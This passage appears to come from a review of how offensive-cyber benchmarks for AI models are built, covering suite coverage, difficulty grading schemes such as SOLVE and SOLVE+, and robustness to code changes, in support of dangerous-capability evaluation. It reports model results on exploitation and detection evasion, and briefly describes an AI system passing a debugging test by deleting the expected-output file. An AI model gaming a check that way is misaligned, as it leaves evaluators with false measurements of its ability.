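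Weaponization was a bottleneck in nine of the 13 attacks and accounted for about 36% of the cost on average. Reconnaissance was a bottleneck in seven and accounted for 19%. Exploitation, the stage whose name best fits most public suites, was a bottleneck in only four and accounted for about 10%. An attacker may write an exploit long before using it, and an expert could reasonably count that work as weaponization, so these figures don't show that those suites test the wrong thing. They do suggest that reconnaissance gets less attention than its cost warrants.

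The estimates are rough because they are based on only thirteen attacks, all unusually damaging, and on experts who all worked for the same company. The SolarWinds case alone raises the average cost of the last stage, among attacks where that stage was a bottleneck, from $16,500 to $525,000. A stage that is expensive for people may also stay expensive with AI, for example because it involves waiting for a victim to act. The researchers therefore used their own judgement to assess where AI could help, and then ran tests.

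Google DeepMind describes the framework as covering "every phase of the cyberattack chain", and it does so in the first sense of coverage. The researchers list 32 representative techniques, with eight under exploitation and three to five under each of the other stages. For the tests, they took 50 challenges from Irregular's private library, covering the library's three groups and a range of difficulty.

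The four techniques listed under actions on objectives all concern getting data out of a network, and none concerns sabotage. A decision maker worried about damage to a power station would therefore not find that harm covered, even though the list includes the stage. Phishing is among the seven kinds of attack, but no listed technique involves deceiving a person. The list is a selection, so the full set may be wider. It also doesn't give the number of challenges for each technique.

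The results support testing several stages. An experimental version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of the 50 challenges. Its success rate was 40% on operational security, which includes avoiding detection, and 30% on malware development, but only 11% on reconnaissance and 6% on exploiting vulnerabilities. A suite that tested only exploitation would have missed the tasks the model did best. The groups of challenges were small, though, and may have differed in difficulty, so the ordering is better evidence than the exact percentages.

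### What public suites contain

The oldest approach among public suites is to collect capture-the-flag challenges. *NYU CTF Bench* (Shao, Jancheska and colleagues, 2024) contains 200 from a competition that New York University runs each year. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) contains 40 from four competitions for professionals. Both use the six categories standard in such contests. One of these is "binary exploitation", which means attacking compiled programs, often through memory errors.

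*CVE-Bench* (2025) consists of 40 real vulnerabilities (CVEs) in web applications, all with a severity score of at least 9.0 out of 10. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) was a competition in which autonomous systems had to find and repair flaws that the organisers had planted in open-source software. The *Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)* has 15 original challenges based on ATT&CK techniques. CAIBench, from the security company Alias Robotics, is a collection of evaluations that includes existing suites.

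| Suite | Contents | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| NYU CTF Bench | 200 challenges: cryptography 52, reverse engineering 51, binary exploitation 39, miscellaneous 24, web 19, forensics 15 | Large real codebases; networks |
| Cybench | 40 challenges: cryptography 16, web 8, reverse engineering 6, forensics 4, miscellaneous 4, binary exploitation 2 | Very little binary exploitation; networks |
| 3CB | 15 original challenges across attack techniques | Too few to repeat most techniques |
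| CVE-Bench | 40 web CVEs, mainly in content management; 7 in AI applications | Everything outside the web; less severe flaws |
| BountyBench | 40 flaws: access control 14, data integrity 9, insecure design 8, injection 3, others 6; each used for detection, exploitation and repair | Browsers, operating systems; almost no C or C++ |
| AIxCC | Planted flaws in C and Java programs; finding and repair | Full exploits; web applications; networks |
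| CyberGym | 1,507 flaws in 188 projects, with 28 kinds of crash; almost all C or C++ | Logic flaws, cryptography, web and mobile applications |
| ExploitGym | 898 flaws: userspace 520, V8 185, Linux kernel 193 | Windows, iOS, Android; outcomes short of running code |
| CAIBench | CTFs, attack-and-defence contests, ranges, knowledge questions and privacy tests | Shares the gaps of the suites it includes |

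CyberGym has 28 kinds of crash, but the three most common make up 60% of its challenges, and the 14 rarest together make up about 5%. Crashes from improper reads outnumber those from improper writes by roughly four to one, although writing to the wrong place in memory generally gives an attacker more control than reading from it. These proportions reflect what Google's automated testing service, the source of the flaws, happened to find. Wang and colleagues resampled the challenges so that projects and crash types counted more evenly, and their conclusions held. This supports comparisons between models on memory errors, but not on vulnerability types that the suite leaves out.

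BountyBench has a similar skew, in this case because many of its reports come from huntr, a bounty platform that specialises in tools for building or running AI. More than half of its 25 systems are such tools, including MLflow and vLLM. Its access-control flaws may well be typical of those in other software, but confirming this would require data from outside the suite.

Combining suites adds less coverage than their sizes suggest. *HackWorld* (2025) tests agents on 36 web challenges, of which 26 come from the NYU collection, eight from Cybench and two from another CTF suite. Cybench has only eight web challenges, so HackWorld appears to reuse all of them. ExploitGym took most of its userspace flaws from the CyberGym collection. A developer that reports low scores on both CyberGym and ExploitGym has usefully tested two stages of work, but because the suites overlap, they cover well under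 2,405 distinct flaws (1,507 plus 898).

Even together, these suites leave much of an attack untested. They barely test avoiding security monitoring, keeping access to a machine over time or moving through a company's network. Google's researchers concluded the same about existing evaluations in 2025. The suites also largely omit commercial systems that many organisations depend on, such as Windows and industrial controllers, partly because builders favour open-source software, which they can freely copy and freeze. The private suites and ranges that Irregular and AISI run fill some of these gaps.

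### Puzzles that count as coverage

A category can contain challenges that have little to do with it. In one NYU forensics challenge, the player gets a file of seemingly random numbers and is told that it is supposed to be a QR code. Solving it takes some programming and a little imagination, but no knowledge of how investigators examine a compromised machine. It still counts as one of only 15 forensics challenges.

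Such puzzles have some value because a failure may reveal a basic weakness. An agent that can't turn numbers into an image is unlikely to manage a long attack. But anyone who treats the category label as the capability tested would wrongly conclude that an agent has forensic skill if it solves the QR code puzzle, or lacks it if it fails.

Cybench acknowledges that some CTF challenges are "toy" tasks while others closely simulate professional hacking, and it argues that carefully chosen ones are effective proxies for real work. A year later, BountyBench, which has the same lead author, described the artificial nature of CTFs as Cybench's key limitation. These positions are compatible, because a proxy can track ability well enough to compare models and still be a poor basis for claims about particular types of vulnerability.

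The mismatch is larger for cryptography, which accounts for 40% of Cybench and 26% of NYU CTF Bench, largely because cryptographic puzzles make good contests. In BountyBench, which reflects what organisations paid for, cryptographic failures account for one flaw in 40. Bounties are an imperfect measure of risk, and a serious break in a widely used cipher would matter enormously, but most cryptography challenges in competitions involve weak schemes designed to be broken. Cybench covers six categories but has only two challenges in binary exploitation, the category closest to the exploit-building in OpenAI's Critical threshold, so it provides little evidence for a decision about that threshold.

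Even when the flaw is real, a challenge's label can misdescribe what a solver did. In ExploitGym, GPT-5.5 captured the flag in 210 challenges, but only 120 of those solutions used the intended vulnerability, and the rest exploited a different one. Cromulence had the same problem with its hand-built challenges, though with a much less capable solver. Wang and colleagues used AI judges to identify the flaw exploited in each successful attempt. On 58 attempts that human experts had also labelled, one judge agreed with the experts every time and the other agreed on 56.

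### Coverage that outsiders cannot check

This criticism is possible because the suites are public. Anyone can open the NYU collection, find the QR code and decide how much to discount the forensics score. Outsiders have only a description of three groups and a list of techniques for the 50 challenges in Google DeepMind's test, so they can't tell whether a challenge under "reconnaissance" requires a realistic search for information or is a puzzle given that label.

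Public access also helps outside users find broken challenges. *CyberEvolver* (2026), a study of agents that improve their own methods, used NYU CTF Bench and could run only 192 of the 200 challenges. Seven of the other eight failed because servers or networks did not start, and five of those seven were web challenges. The suite has 19 web challenges, so the study lost about a quarter of that category but only 4% of the whole suite. If something similar happened in a private suite and nobody noticed, each broken challenge would be scored as a model failure, and the model would look weak in that category.

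There is nonetheless a strong case for keeping challenges private, because a model's training data may include a public challenge and its solution. A private suite may therefore give more accurate results on each challenge, even though its composition is harder to judge. Builders can make the composition easier to judge by publishing the number of challenges for each vulnerability type, target and attack stage, which reveals little that would help a model cheat. Outsiders would still have to trust the labels, unless an independent body, such as a government institute, could inspect the challenges.

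### Depth against breadth

With a fixed budget, covering more vulnerability types means including fewer challenges of each. Suppose a suite has 100 challenges and a model would solve half of the flaws of every type. If all 100 challenges cover one type, the standard error of the measured success rate is 5 percentage points. If they are split evenly among ten types, the standard error for each type is about 16 points, so the model could easily appear to solve around 35% of one type and 65% of another when it is equally good at both. If they are split among 100 types, each type has only one pass or fail result. Those results are almost useless for comparing types but still give a reasonable average.

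In public suites, the choice of vulnerability types has depended as much on how success can be checked as on any theory of risk. CyberGym could grow to 1,507 challenges because tools called sanitizers automatically detect memory errors when a program runs, and because Google's testing service had already collected thousands of examples. Wang and colleagues give both as reasons for their scope. No comparable tool can recognise every case in which a website shows one customer another customer's records, because it would need the site's rules on who is allowed to see what. Zhang and colleagues therefore wrote the checks for BountyBench by hand, and adding a system or task took them up to tens of hours. Suites tend to have the most tasks for vulnerabilities that can be graded automatically, so a builder who simply adds whatever is easiest to add will get more memory errors.

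A deep suite is better than a broad one when the decision concerns a specific capability. ExploitBench, for instance, covers only one browser engine. If the worry is that criminals will use a model to break into browsers, many challenges on browser engines are more useful than a mix that includes forensics and cryptography. A deep suite can also be enough to show that a model is dangerous, because a model that reliably builds exploits for the Linux kernel is a serious concern whether or not it can attack websites.

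Breadth deserves priority, however, when a developer wants to show that a model is not dangerous, at least across the vulnerability types that could produce the harm in question. A few challenges of one type provide weak evidence that a model lacks ability on that type. If a suite has none, it provides evidence only to the extent that ability on other types predicts ability on the missing one. The kernel results in ExploitGym suggest that such predictions work fairly well for identifying the leading models but poorly for estimating their success rates.

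A builder can also cover many vulnerability types thinly and a few in depth, using the threat model to choose the few. The thin coverage can reveal an unexpected strength, which the builder can then investigate with more challenges. But a model that fails the one or two challenges for a type may still be strong at it.

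## Difficulty levels and how they are assigned

What a failure shows about a model depends on how hard the challenge was. A model that fails a trivial challenge is probably weak at that type of flaw, but one that fails a challenge only a few specialists could solve may still be dangerous. Builders therefore need to grade difficulty accurately enough to support the conclusions people draw from the scores.

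### Below, at and above the threshold

Gekker and colleagues recommend testing at the capability threshold and within some margin of it. Challenges below the threshold can show that a model is approaching it, which gives the developer time to prepare safeguards. They also help catch faults in the test. If a model that writes good software fails even the easiest challenges, the cause is probably a broken server or a missing tool rather than a lack of ability.

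Challenges at the threshold matter most for the decision. Challenges above it show how far past the threshold a model has gone, and they keep the suite useful for later models. Without them, scores bunch together near the top, as they were close to doing on AISI's expert-level CTF challenges by July 2026. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95% on those challenges and its predecessor, GPT-5.5, scored 85%, with margins of error of about 10 and 12 points respectively. The two models differed more on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which Sol completed in seven of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in two.

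Gekker and colleagues add that a suite of similar difficulty throughout can also be useful, though they don't say when. One case is when a decision depends only on whether a model has reached the threshold. Spreading a fixed number of challenges evenly over five levels leaves only a fifth of them at the threshold, which makes the result there less precise, just as splitting them among many vulnerability types does. Similar difficulty also makes vulnerability types easier to compare. Otherwise, a model might do worse on web flaws only because the web challenges were harder.

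OpenAI used a set of fairly uniform difficulty to measure how consistently GPT-5.6 found vulnerabilities. The set contained 34 CVE-Bench challenges whose flaws OpenAI's security experts consider relatively straightforward. Consistency matters because a model that succeeds on its first try gives defenders fewer failed attempts to notice.

The drawback of a uniform suite is that it depends heavily on accurate difficulty grades. If the builder misjudges the level, every challenge will be too easy or too hard.

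### Authors' labels

The easiest way to grade a challenge's difficulty is to ask the person who wrote it. In NYU CTF Bench, the competition's authors assigned each challenge between 1 and 500 points. AISI describes its levels by human expertise, such as "technical non-expert" and "apprentice", which gives outsiders a better idea of what a pass means.

Challenge authors know the solution, so they can judge what it requires, but they may underestimate how hard it is to find a flaw they planted themselves. A bigger problem is that words like "easy" mean different things in different suites. In the July tests, GPT-5.6 Sol solved each of Irregular's 22 medium and hard "Atomic" challenges (short tasks with one objective) at least once. It solved only 5 of the 44 challenges that Irregular labelled Easy in FrontierCyber, the firm's benchmark of real systems. If one firm's "Easy" can be much harder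 than its own "hard", labels from unrelated competitions are not safe to combine.

### Human solving records

A builder can rate difficulty by human performance instead of relying on the opinion of the challenge's author. Cybench uses first solve time, the time the first team in the original competition took to solve the challenge. Zhang and colleagues report times ranging from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes.

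First solve time predicted the results of AI models well in 2024. Without guidance, none of the eight models that Zhang and colleagues tested on Cybench solved a challenge with a first solve time above 11 minutes, while most attempts at the quicker challenges succeeded. Frontier models now solve practically all of Cybench, so its solve times no longer distinguish the best ones. The 2024 result is still good evidence that difficulty for humans and difficulty for models were closely related at the time, at least for competition puzzles.

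First solve time has several faults, however, one of which is that it can include time spent waiting. Gekker and colleagues point to cryptography challenges in which a team quickly sees what to do but then has to let a computer try a huge number of possibilities. The recorded time then depends more on the computer's speed than on the difficulty of the idea. Cryptography accounts for 40% of Cybench, so this could affect a good part of the suite.

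Teams also choose which challenges to attempt and when. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE*, which describes the firm's own scoring system, notes that a team may start with the challenges worth the most points or those that suit its members, and that time zones affect when people work. An easy challenge will therefore look hard if every team leaves it until the second morning.

Competitions also differ in size and in the skill of their teams. Cybench takes 17 challenges from a competition with 4,493 teams and nine from one with 831. If each team had a 0.1% chance of solving a given challenge in the first hour, the chance that at least one team would do so is about 99% in the larger competition and 56% in the smaller one. The same challenge would therefore tend to have a shorter first solve time in the larger competition, though differences in skill could widen this gap or reverse it.

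Counting how many teams solved a challenge avoids the problem of waiting, but the count still depends on who took part and what they chose to attempt. Both measures also require a competition, which is expensive for a new challenge and reveals it to the public. Competitors are also no longer all human. Anthropic's *Claude is competitive with humans in (some) cyber competitions* (2025) describes entering Claude in seven contests in the first half of 2025. In one of them, after an adjustment for a late start, Claude kept pace with the fastest human team for about the first 17 minutes. A first solve time from a recent competition may therefore be an AI system's time.

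### SOLVE: a structured judgement

Irregular's alternative is SOLVE (Scoring Obstacle Levels in Vulnerabilities & Exploits). An expert who knows the solution answers questions about the challenge, and formulas turn the answers into a score from 0 to 10. The score still depends on judgement, but other experts can see which answers produced it and dispute them individually.

SOLVE can score a complete challenge but not a vulnerability alone. Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, has no SOLVE score because its difficulty depends on what the solver knows, which program uses the library and what the solver has to achieve. The score of a challenge built around Heartbleed changes if the builder withholds the source code, adds a hint or switches on a protection.

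The score has four components, each from 0 to 10:

| Component | What the expert judges |
|---|---|
| Code analysis | How readable the code is; how complex it is; how long it is; how much of it an attacker can reach |
| Vulnerability discovery | How complicated the flaw or chain of flaws is; how many CWE types it involves; whether it lies in one function or depends on several programs or machines |
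| Exploit development | How complicated the main part of the exploit is; how many techniques it needs; how much supporting code is needed to deliver it |
| Expert knowledge | How much specialist knowledge the solver needs, for instance in cryptography |

SOLVE combines the four scores with a variation on a smooth maximum, a function whose result is close to its largest input but rises a little when the others are high. An average would understate the difficulty of a challenge that is hard in only one respect. If a challenge scores 8 for code analysis and 2 for everything else, the average is 3.5, which would make it Easy, even though a solver who can't understand the code won't get any further. The version of the function that Irregular later published for SOLVE+ gives a combined score of 8.0.

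Irregular suggests dividing the scale into four bands:

- 0 to 3.9, Easy: a newcomer to security research can solve it.
- 4.0 to 6.9, Medium: it usually takes an experienced researcher.
- 7.0 to 8.9, Hard: it usually takes an expert.
- 9.0 to 10, Expert: it usually requires top skills.

### How well SOLVE predicts human results

Irregular tested the system on 16 challenges from DownUnderCTF 2023, an Australian competition in which 1,424 teams solved at least one challenge. It compared the SOLVE scores with three other measures using R², the share of the variation in one measure that a straight-line fit to the other explains.

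| SOLVE score compared with | R² |
|---|---|
| Authors' stated difficulty, from Beginner to Hard | 0.79 |
| Number of teams that solved the challenge (log scale) | 0.83 |
| First solve time (log scale) | 0.72 |

The two human records had an R² of 0.88 with each other, and Irregular argues that no predictor of difficulty should be expected to do better than that. SOLVE did well by this standard, particularly since it does not require holding a competition.

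But with only 16 challenges, a standard 95% confidence interval for the R² of 0.83 runs from about 0.57 to 0.94. Irregular also chose challenges that span a wide range of difficulty, which tends to raise R² because it is easier to tell a beginner's exercise from a very hard problem than to rank two hard ones. Builders working near a threshold mostly need to rank hard problems against each other.

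The test also leaves out how well the authors' own labels predicted the number of teams that solved each challenge, which would help a builder decide whether SOLVE is worth the effort. Irregular describes SOLVE's performance as comparable to those labels. SOLVE's main advantages are supposed to be that it shows where the difficulty lies and that scores from different sources are comparable. The test couldn't show whether scores are comparable across sources, because all 16 challenges came from one competition.

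Irregular acknowledges other limits of the system. Scoring a challenge is slow because it requires close knowledge of the challenge's flaws and intended solution, and two experts may give different scores. Some formulas are too sensitive to their inputs, and others are not sensitive enough. For example, the work needed to make code readable has too little effect on the code analysis score. For a few of the 16 challenges, the scores matched human results poorly. The single score also doesn't show which skills a challenge needs, and nobody has yet compared SOLVE scores with human results on a large scale.

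SOLVE's scope is its most serious limit for decisions about the most dangerous capabilities. It covers only challenges that provide the code and focus on finding and exploiting flaws, and it can't grade a search for a flaw that the scorer doesn't already know about. OpenAI's Critical threshold concerns zero-days in hardened systems, so SOLVE can't score the challenges closest to that threshold.

### SOLVE+: grading a whole operation

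Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* extends the method to scenarios with many steps. It keeps vulnerability research and exploit development, and adds four capabilities: reconnaissance, operational security (mainly avoiding detection), social engineering (deceiving people), and planning and orchestration. The six capabilities are divided into 21 parts. A reference table explains the possible scores for each part, and a second expert reviews the scores before Irregular uses the scenario.

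The scorer first divides the scenario into steps and grades every capability except planning for each step. If *c1* to *cn* are the scores for a step and *n* is their number, the step's score is:

ln(e^c1 + e^c2 + … + e^cn − (n − 1))

A capability that a step doesn't need scores 0 and adds e^0 = 1 to the sum, so subtracting n − 1 removes its contribution. A step that scores 3.0 for exploit development and 1.9 for operational security gets 3.2 overall, and a step with two scores of 3.0 gets 3.7. The same formula combines the step scores into a scenario score. Irregular then adds a fifth of the planning score, so planning can contribute at most two points.

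Irregular's worked example is a ten-step exercise based on the known methods of APT29, a group that many attribute to Russian foreign intelligence. The hardest step scores 3.4 (Easy), but the whole scenario scores 5.4 (Medium). Planning accounts for about 0.8 of the two-point difference, and the other steps account for the rest. The formula thus reflects the fact that a solver can manage each part of a long attack separately and still fail to complete them all.

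The size of these adjustments is less certain. Irregular calls the two-point limit on planning its best current estimate, and it has not published a test of SOLVE+ against human results like the one for SOLVE. It recommends reading the scores for each step alongside the total, because two scenarios with the same total can require very different skills. SOLVE+ treats malware development as a mix of ordinary programming and skills it already covers, so it does not include it as a separate capability.

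### When there is an easier solution

All these methods grade a challenge by a solution that somebody expects or has already seen, but its actual difficulty depends on the easiest way to pass it. Gekker and colleagues describe a case in which evaluators gave an AI system a debugging task and scored it on whether its output matched the contents of a file. The system deleted the file and returned an empty output, which earned a nearly perfect score. Because the system could pass by thinking to delete the file, a grade based on how hard the debugging was would not have measured the task's actual difficulty.

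Such a shortcut makes the difficulty grade meaningless, because a model can pass without having the minimum ability the grade is supposed to indicate. Gekker and colleagues therefore want builders to map every output that would count as a pass and to be highly confident that none is easier to produce than the intended one. This is feasible for a small program with a narrow objective, but nearly impossible for a browser or an operating system, because the builder would have to know about every flaw in the software.

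A model can also solve a challenge in an unintended way without using a trick. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a challenge from ExploitBench, which tests whether models can exploit known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra received one flaw's description and patch but failed to exploit it. It then recalled a different published flaw and used that to run its own code. Astra scored 100% on the benchmark, and OpenAI believes exposure to historical vulnerabilities may have inflated the result.

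Evaluators can reject solutions that exploit a flaw other than the intended one, as ExploitGym does. This keeps the difficulty grade accurate but discards evidence of capability, since exploiting a different flaw in a real browser engine is still a dangerous skill. They can instead accept the solution and grade the route the model took. If the challenge was graded Hard but the model took a route that a newcomer could have found, the pass counts as evidence of a newcomer's skill.

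### Predicting difficulty and checking it afterwards

FrontierCyber has to take the second approach, because its challenges have no intended solution. Irregular predicts each challenge's difficulty before any model attempts it and revises the estimate after the run.

The prediction uses features of the system and the task, including the programming language, how much scrutiny the code has already received, how often people have found flaws in it, the agent's starting privileges, the strength of the defences and the number of flaws the agent will probably have to combine. For a phone, the scorer takes the score of the most similar piece of software, such as a browser if the attack begins with a web link, and multiplies it by factors for the point of entry, the objective and the device's settings. The challenges are then sorted by score into Easy, Medium, Hard and Elite bands.

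After the run, experts examine the routes the models took, including partial ones. Irregular places markers in the systems to make partial progress visible. For example, it installed an app with a distinctive name on one phone. A browser shouldn't be able to detect which apps are on the phone, so if that name appears in the model's reasoning, the model has probably got past one of the browser's restrictions, even if it never reaches the objective.

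This revision is better at lowering grades than raising them. A verified solution shows that a challenge is no harder than the route the model used, so experts can lower a grade that was too high. A challenge that no model solves could be extremely hard, impossible, or fairly easy by a route that every model missed, so its grade remains mostly a prediction.

Difficulty ratings could also become circular. If evaluators moved a challenge to an easier band merely because a model had solved it, no model could ever do well on Hard challenges. Irregular's approach avoids this if experts judge the skill that the route required, whoever found it. But as models become more capable, experts may find it harder to remember how difficult a route seemed before a model found it.

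Irregular advises people to judge a model's capability by its results on the whole suite, because any one difficulty prediction may be wrong. Errors in individual predictions matter less if they are independent, because they tend to cancel out. They would not cancel out if, for example, the formula consistently overrated the difficulty of code that people had examined for years.

### GPT-6 Astra and the Hard band

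FrontierCyber's published results allow a rough check on the predictions. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares that model with GPT-5.6 Sol on the same snapshot of the benchmark. OpenAI had published Sol's results on an earlier snapshot in July, with the number of challenges in each band:

| Predicted band | GPT-5.6 Sol, July | GPT-5.6 Sol, September | GPT-6 Astra, September |
|---|---|---|---|
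| Easy | 5 of 44 (11%) | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 10 of 77 (13%) | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 4 of 67 (6%) | 17% | 39% |

Neither model solved an Elite challenge. If the predictions had been accurate, each model's success rate should have fallen with each harder band. Astra did much better on Easy challenges than on the others, but it solved a larger share of the Hard challenges than of the Medium ones. Sol's September success rate was almost flat, rising slightly with predicted difficulty.

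Chance could explain the reversal. Irregular and OpenAI did not publish the sizes of the three bands for September, but the totals limit what they could be. There were 226 challenges, including seven Elite ones, and Astra solved 86 while Sol solved 34. These totals match the rounded percentages only if about 35 to 50 challenges were Easy, which leaves roughly 170 to 185 for Medium and Hard together. For any split that fits, a gap of nine points or more between two equally difficult bands would occur by chance about 20% to 30% of the time. Some challenges may also share a system, so finding a single flaw could solve several at once, which would make large chance gaps more common.

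The predictions may also be systematically wrong. Both reports group the challenges by predicted difficulty, so the bands don't reflect what experts learned from the solutions. The features Irregular uses describe the whole system, but a heavily defended system can still contain one simple mistake. If several systems in the Hard band had such mistakes, Astra's rate there would rise even if the model had done nothing that would normally be hard.

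Changes in the benchmark probably contributed too. In July, Sol solved Hard challenges about half as often as Medium ones, but in September nominally the same model solved Hard challenges slightly more often than Medium ones. Irregular may have added different challenges or improved the software that connects the model to its tools. Difficulty also drifts over time, so Irregular's caution about comparing models across snapshots applies to comparing difficulty bands as well.

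Fourth, the predictions may have been reasonable for people but wrong for Astra. The model may be especially good at what makes Hard challenges hard for a human researcher, such as reading a lot of complicated code. The published results don't include enough detail about the challenges in each band to test this.

The safest interpretation is that Easy challenges were easier for Astra than the rest, but the Medium and Hard labels may not have reflected any difference in difficulty for it. Irregular originally hoped to use SOLVE to report that a model consistently solves challenges at one level, struggles at a higher one and can't solve those above that. That is possible only if success falls steadily as difficulty rises. An evaluator who knew only that Astra failed 70% of Medium challenges would have been wrong to expect it to do worse on Hard ones.

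### Difficulty for people and for models

Irregular acknowledges that it is unclear, "even in theory", whether difficulty is similar for people and models. The evidence suggests that difficulty for people and difficulty for models are related but can differ a lot on particular tasks.

In Anthropic's 2025 competitions, Claude usually struggled with the same challenges as everyone else. It solved 19 of 20 in one contest, and the one it missed had the lowest solve rate among human teams, about 14%. Claude and about 70% of the human teams solved nothing in PlaidCTF, a much harder contest.

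Claude also failed in ways that a person would not. In a network defence contest, one server displayed an animated aquarium made of text characters whenever anyone logged in. The animation filled Claude's working memory, which the system then summarised, and the next copy of Claude had no record that it had been trying to log in. The animation would have been only a minor distraction for a person, so neither a challenge author nor a scoring formula would have raised the difficulty rating because of it.

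Extra time also helped Claude less than it would usually help a person. In a contest run by Airbnb, Claude solved 13 of 30 challenges in the first hour but only two more in the following two days. Newer models make better use of time. Astra, for example, worked for 29 hours before its first successful attack on a browser in OpenAI's tests. So the relationship between human solving time and model success may be strong for one generation of models but quite different for the next.

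In 2026, Irregular's Atomic challenges provided some evidence that the gap persists. Astra's average success rate was 100% in network attacks and in vulnerability research and exploitation, but only 52% in evasion, almost the same as Sol's 51%. In July, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* had described all 22 challenges as medium or hard, and the evasion challenges may have been at the harder end. But that would not explain why Astra never solved two of the 22, when the weaker Sol had solved all of them at least once. Both must have been evasion challenges, because Astra's averages were perfect elsewhere. Luck is a plausible reason for the two failures, but they are still a reason not to assume that a stronger model can solve everything a weaker one can.

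Builders can grade challenges by how often models solve them instead of by human difficulty. OpenAI did something similar when its older CTF challenges became too easy. It selected 63 challenges that an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex, rarely solved even with a large computing budget. A later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then scored 96.7% on the new set, so what was hard for the earlier model was a poor guide to what would be hard for the later one.

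Irregular has kept the human scale for SOLVE+, partly because difficulty for models is a less established idea and partly because the human scale helps people judge risk. A model that completes a step that would normally take an expert can give a non-expert user that expert's ability, even if the step is easy for the model. A human grade can therefore be the right measure of how much a successful model would help an attacker, but a poor predictor of which challenges the model will solve.

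## Choosing among similar challenges

Users may learn little from a suite that spans the right vulnerability types and difficulty levels if its challenges are near-copies of each other or of puzzles in the models' training data. But some similarity is needed to generalize from results, because a model's failure on ten challenges is evidence about an eleventh only to the extent that the eleventh resembles those ten. Gekker and colleagues ask how a builder could verify that a suite has enough "similar enough" challenges to support such a conclusion, and they leave the question open. It is hard to answer partly because people mean different things by "similar".

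### Four kinds of similarity

Two challenges may contain the same type of vulnerability, require the same skill, yield to the same steps, or have the same pattern of success across models. Some beginners' puzzles from a study by Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues (2026), in *Capture the Flags*, show how these can come apart:

- The password script prints the flag for anyone who types the right password, which the script itself contains. A player can read the password there or delete the line that checks it.
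- The stopping script exits before it prints the flag. A player has to disable the line that makes it exit.
- The scrambled script is the password script after a tool has renamed everything in it, encrypted its text and compressed the result.

The password script and the scrambled script share a vulnerability type, a hard-coded password, but the scrambled one also requires the player to unpack the code. The password script and the stopping script have different flaws but require the same skill, reading a few lines of Python and editing one of them. Two models can also solve the password script differently, one by reading the password and the other by deleting the check. Matching patterns of success don't prove that two challenges need the same skill. Models from late 2025 solved the password script and the stopping script almost every time, but they did equally well on an unrelated puzzle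 about reversing a simple cipher.

Builders mostly group challenges by vulnerability type because the labels already exist. Grouping by which models solve each challenge is closer to what a suite's users need, since they want to predict results on challenges that nobody has tested. But this takes results from many models, and the patterns found so far are weak. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, compared tasks within eight general agent benchmarks, none of them about security. The average correlation between two tasks, based on which agents solved them, ranged from 0.03 to 0.30 across the benchmarks. An agent's result on one task was therefore a poor guide to its result on another in the same benchmark, though most of these benchmarks recorded one attempt per task, so luck probably hid some of the real similarity.

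*How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) examines solution paths in 1,435 attempts by six models on 240 CTF challenges. AI judges searched the record of each attempt for a step where the agent exploited something. Depending on the suite, they found such a step for between 62% and 87% of the recovered flags. In most of the other cases, the flag was exposed or the agent worked it out without a visible attack. Counting only the flags obtained through an attack lowered every model's score by 17% to 23% and changed the ranking considerably. Two challenges with the same label may therefore test different skills, such as exploitation and searching through files.

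### How far small changes move results

A variant keeps a challenge's flaw and changes the details around it. If a model solves the original but not the variant, its success depended on something other than the flaw.

Honarvar and colleagues used a tool to make 23 variants of each of 16 Python challenges from two public suites, Cybench and InterCode. The tool checked with a reference solution that the original attack still worked on each variant. Thirteen model configurations then attempted every version five times, with access to a command line and Python.

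| Change to the program | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 98.0% |
| New names for variables, functions and classes | 97.3% |
| Irrelevant comments | 97.0% |
| Redundant conditions | 95.1% |
| Unused functions | 94.3% |
| Loops that never run | 88.5% |
| All four kinds of addition together | 64.0% |
| New names and all four additions | 55.7% |
| Scrambling, alone or with other changes | 23% to 29% |

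The combined version was no longer than the versions with a single kind of addition, so length alone doesn't explain the fall to 64%. Three of the 16 challenges inflate the figures for scrambled code, because they only require the player to run a script, which works however scrambled it is. If models always solved those three, their success on the other 13 was only about 5% to 12%.

In almost 98% of all failures, the model ran out of its token allowance rather than submitting a wrong answer. Some of these attempts would probably have succeeded with a larger allowance. The original challenges were also very easy, so it is unclear how models would handle changes to challenges they already find difficult.

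*Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis* (Zhu, Bhaskar et al., 2026) uses harder material, the large C and C++ programs in CyberGym. The researchers first noticed that an agent could find a flaw in one version of a program and miss it in the next, although programmers had only tidied the code in between. This is weak evidence by itself that the tidying caused the miss, because an agent that solves a task 63% of the time would give different results on two identical copies in almost half of cases.

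The researchers collected 21 kinds of edit that programmers commonly make, such as moving repeated code into a shared function, and had an AI model apply them to the programs. They kept an edited program only if it passed the original's tests and still contained the flaw. In their main experiment, which used repeated runs, the average success rate across nine combinations of model and agent software fell from 32.8% on the original code to 19.1% on the edited code. Artificial changes like those in the Python study lowered it only to 26.9%. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the rate fell from 63.3% to 36.8% under the natural edits, and quadrupling its budget still left a gap of about 20 points.

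Renaming made little difference in the Python puzzles, but it cut GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate on CyberGym to 30%. Program size may explain some of this, since names help readers navigate a large codebase. The kind of name matters too. Zhu and colleagues let an AI model choose the new names, and it picked more misleading ones than a fixed rule did. Gekker and colleagues had already warned that variable names that refer to unrelated cryptographic standards can mislead a model.

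The CyberGym result should be generalised cautiously. The agents could only read the code, whereas a real attacker could also build and run the program, and the reported rates suggest that the main results come from only about ten tasks. The researchers chose tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol could already solve, which might have favoured the original versions, but a check on eight randomly chosen tasks found a similar drop, from 66.7% to 36.6%.

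Making the opposite edit also tended to reduce success. If an edit reduced success only because it made the code harder to read, the opposite edit should have increased it. One possible explanation is that the models knew the original code, which is public. Another is that the original versions of the tasks happened to suit the model that the researchers used to choose them.

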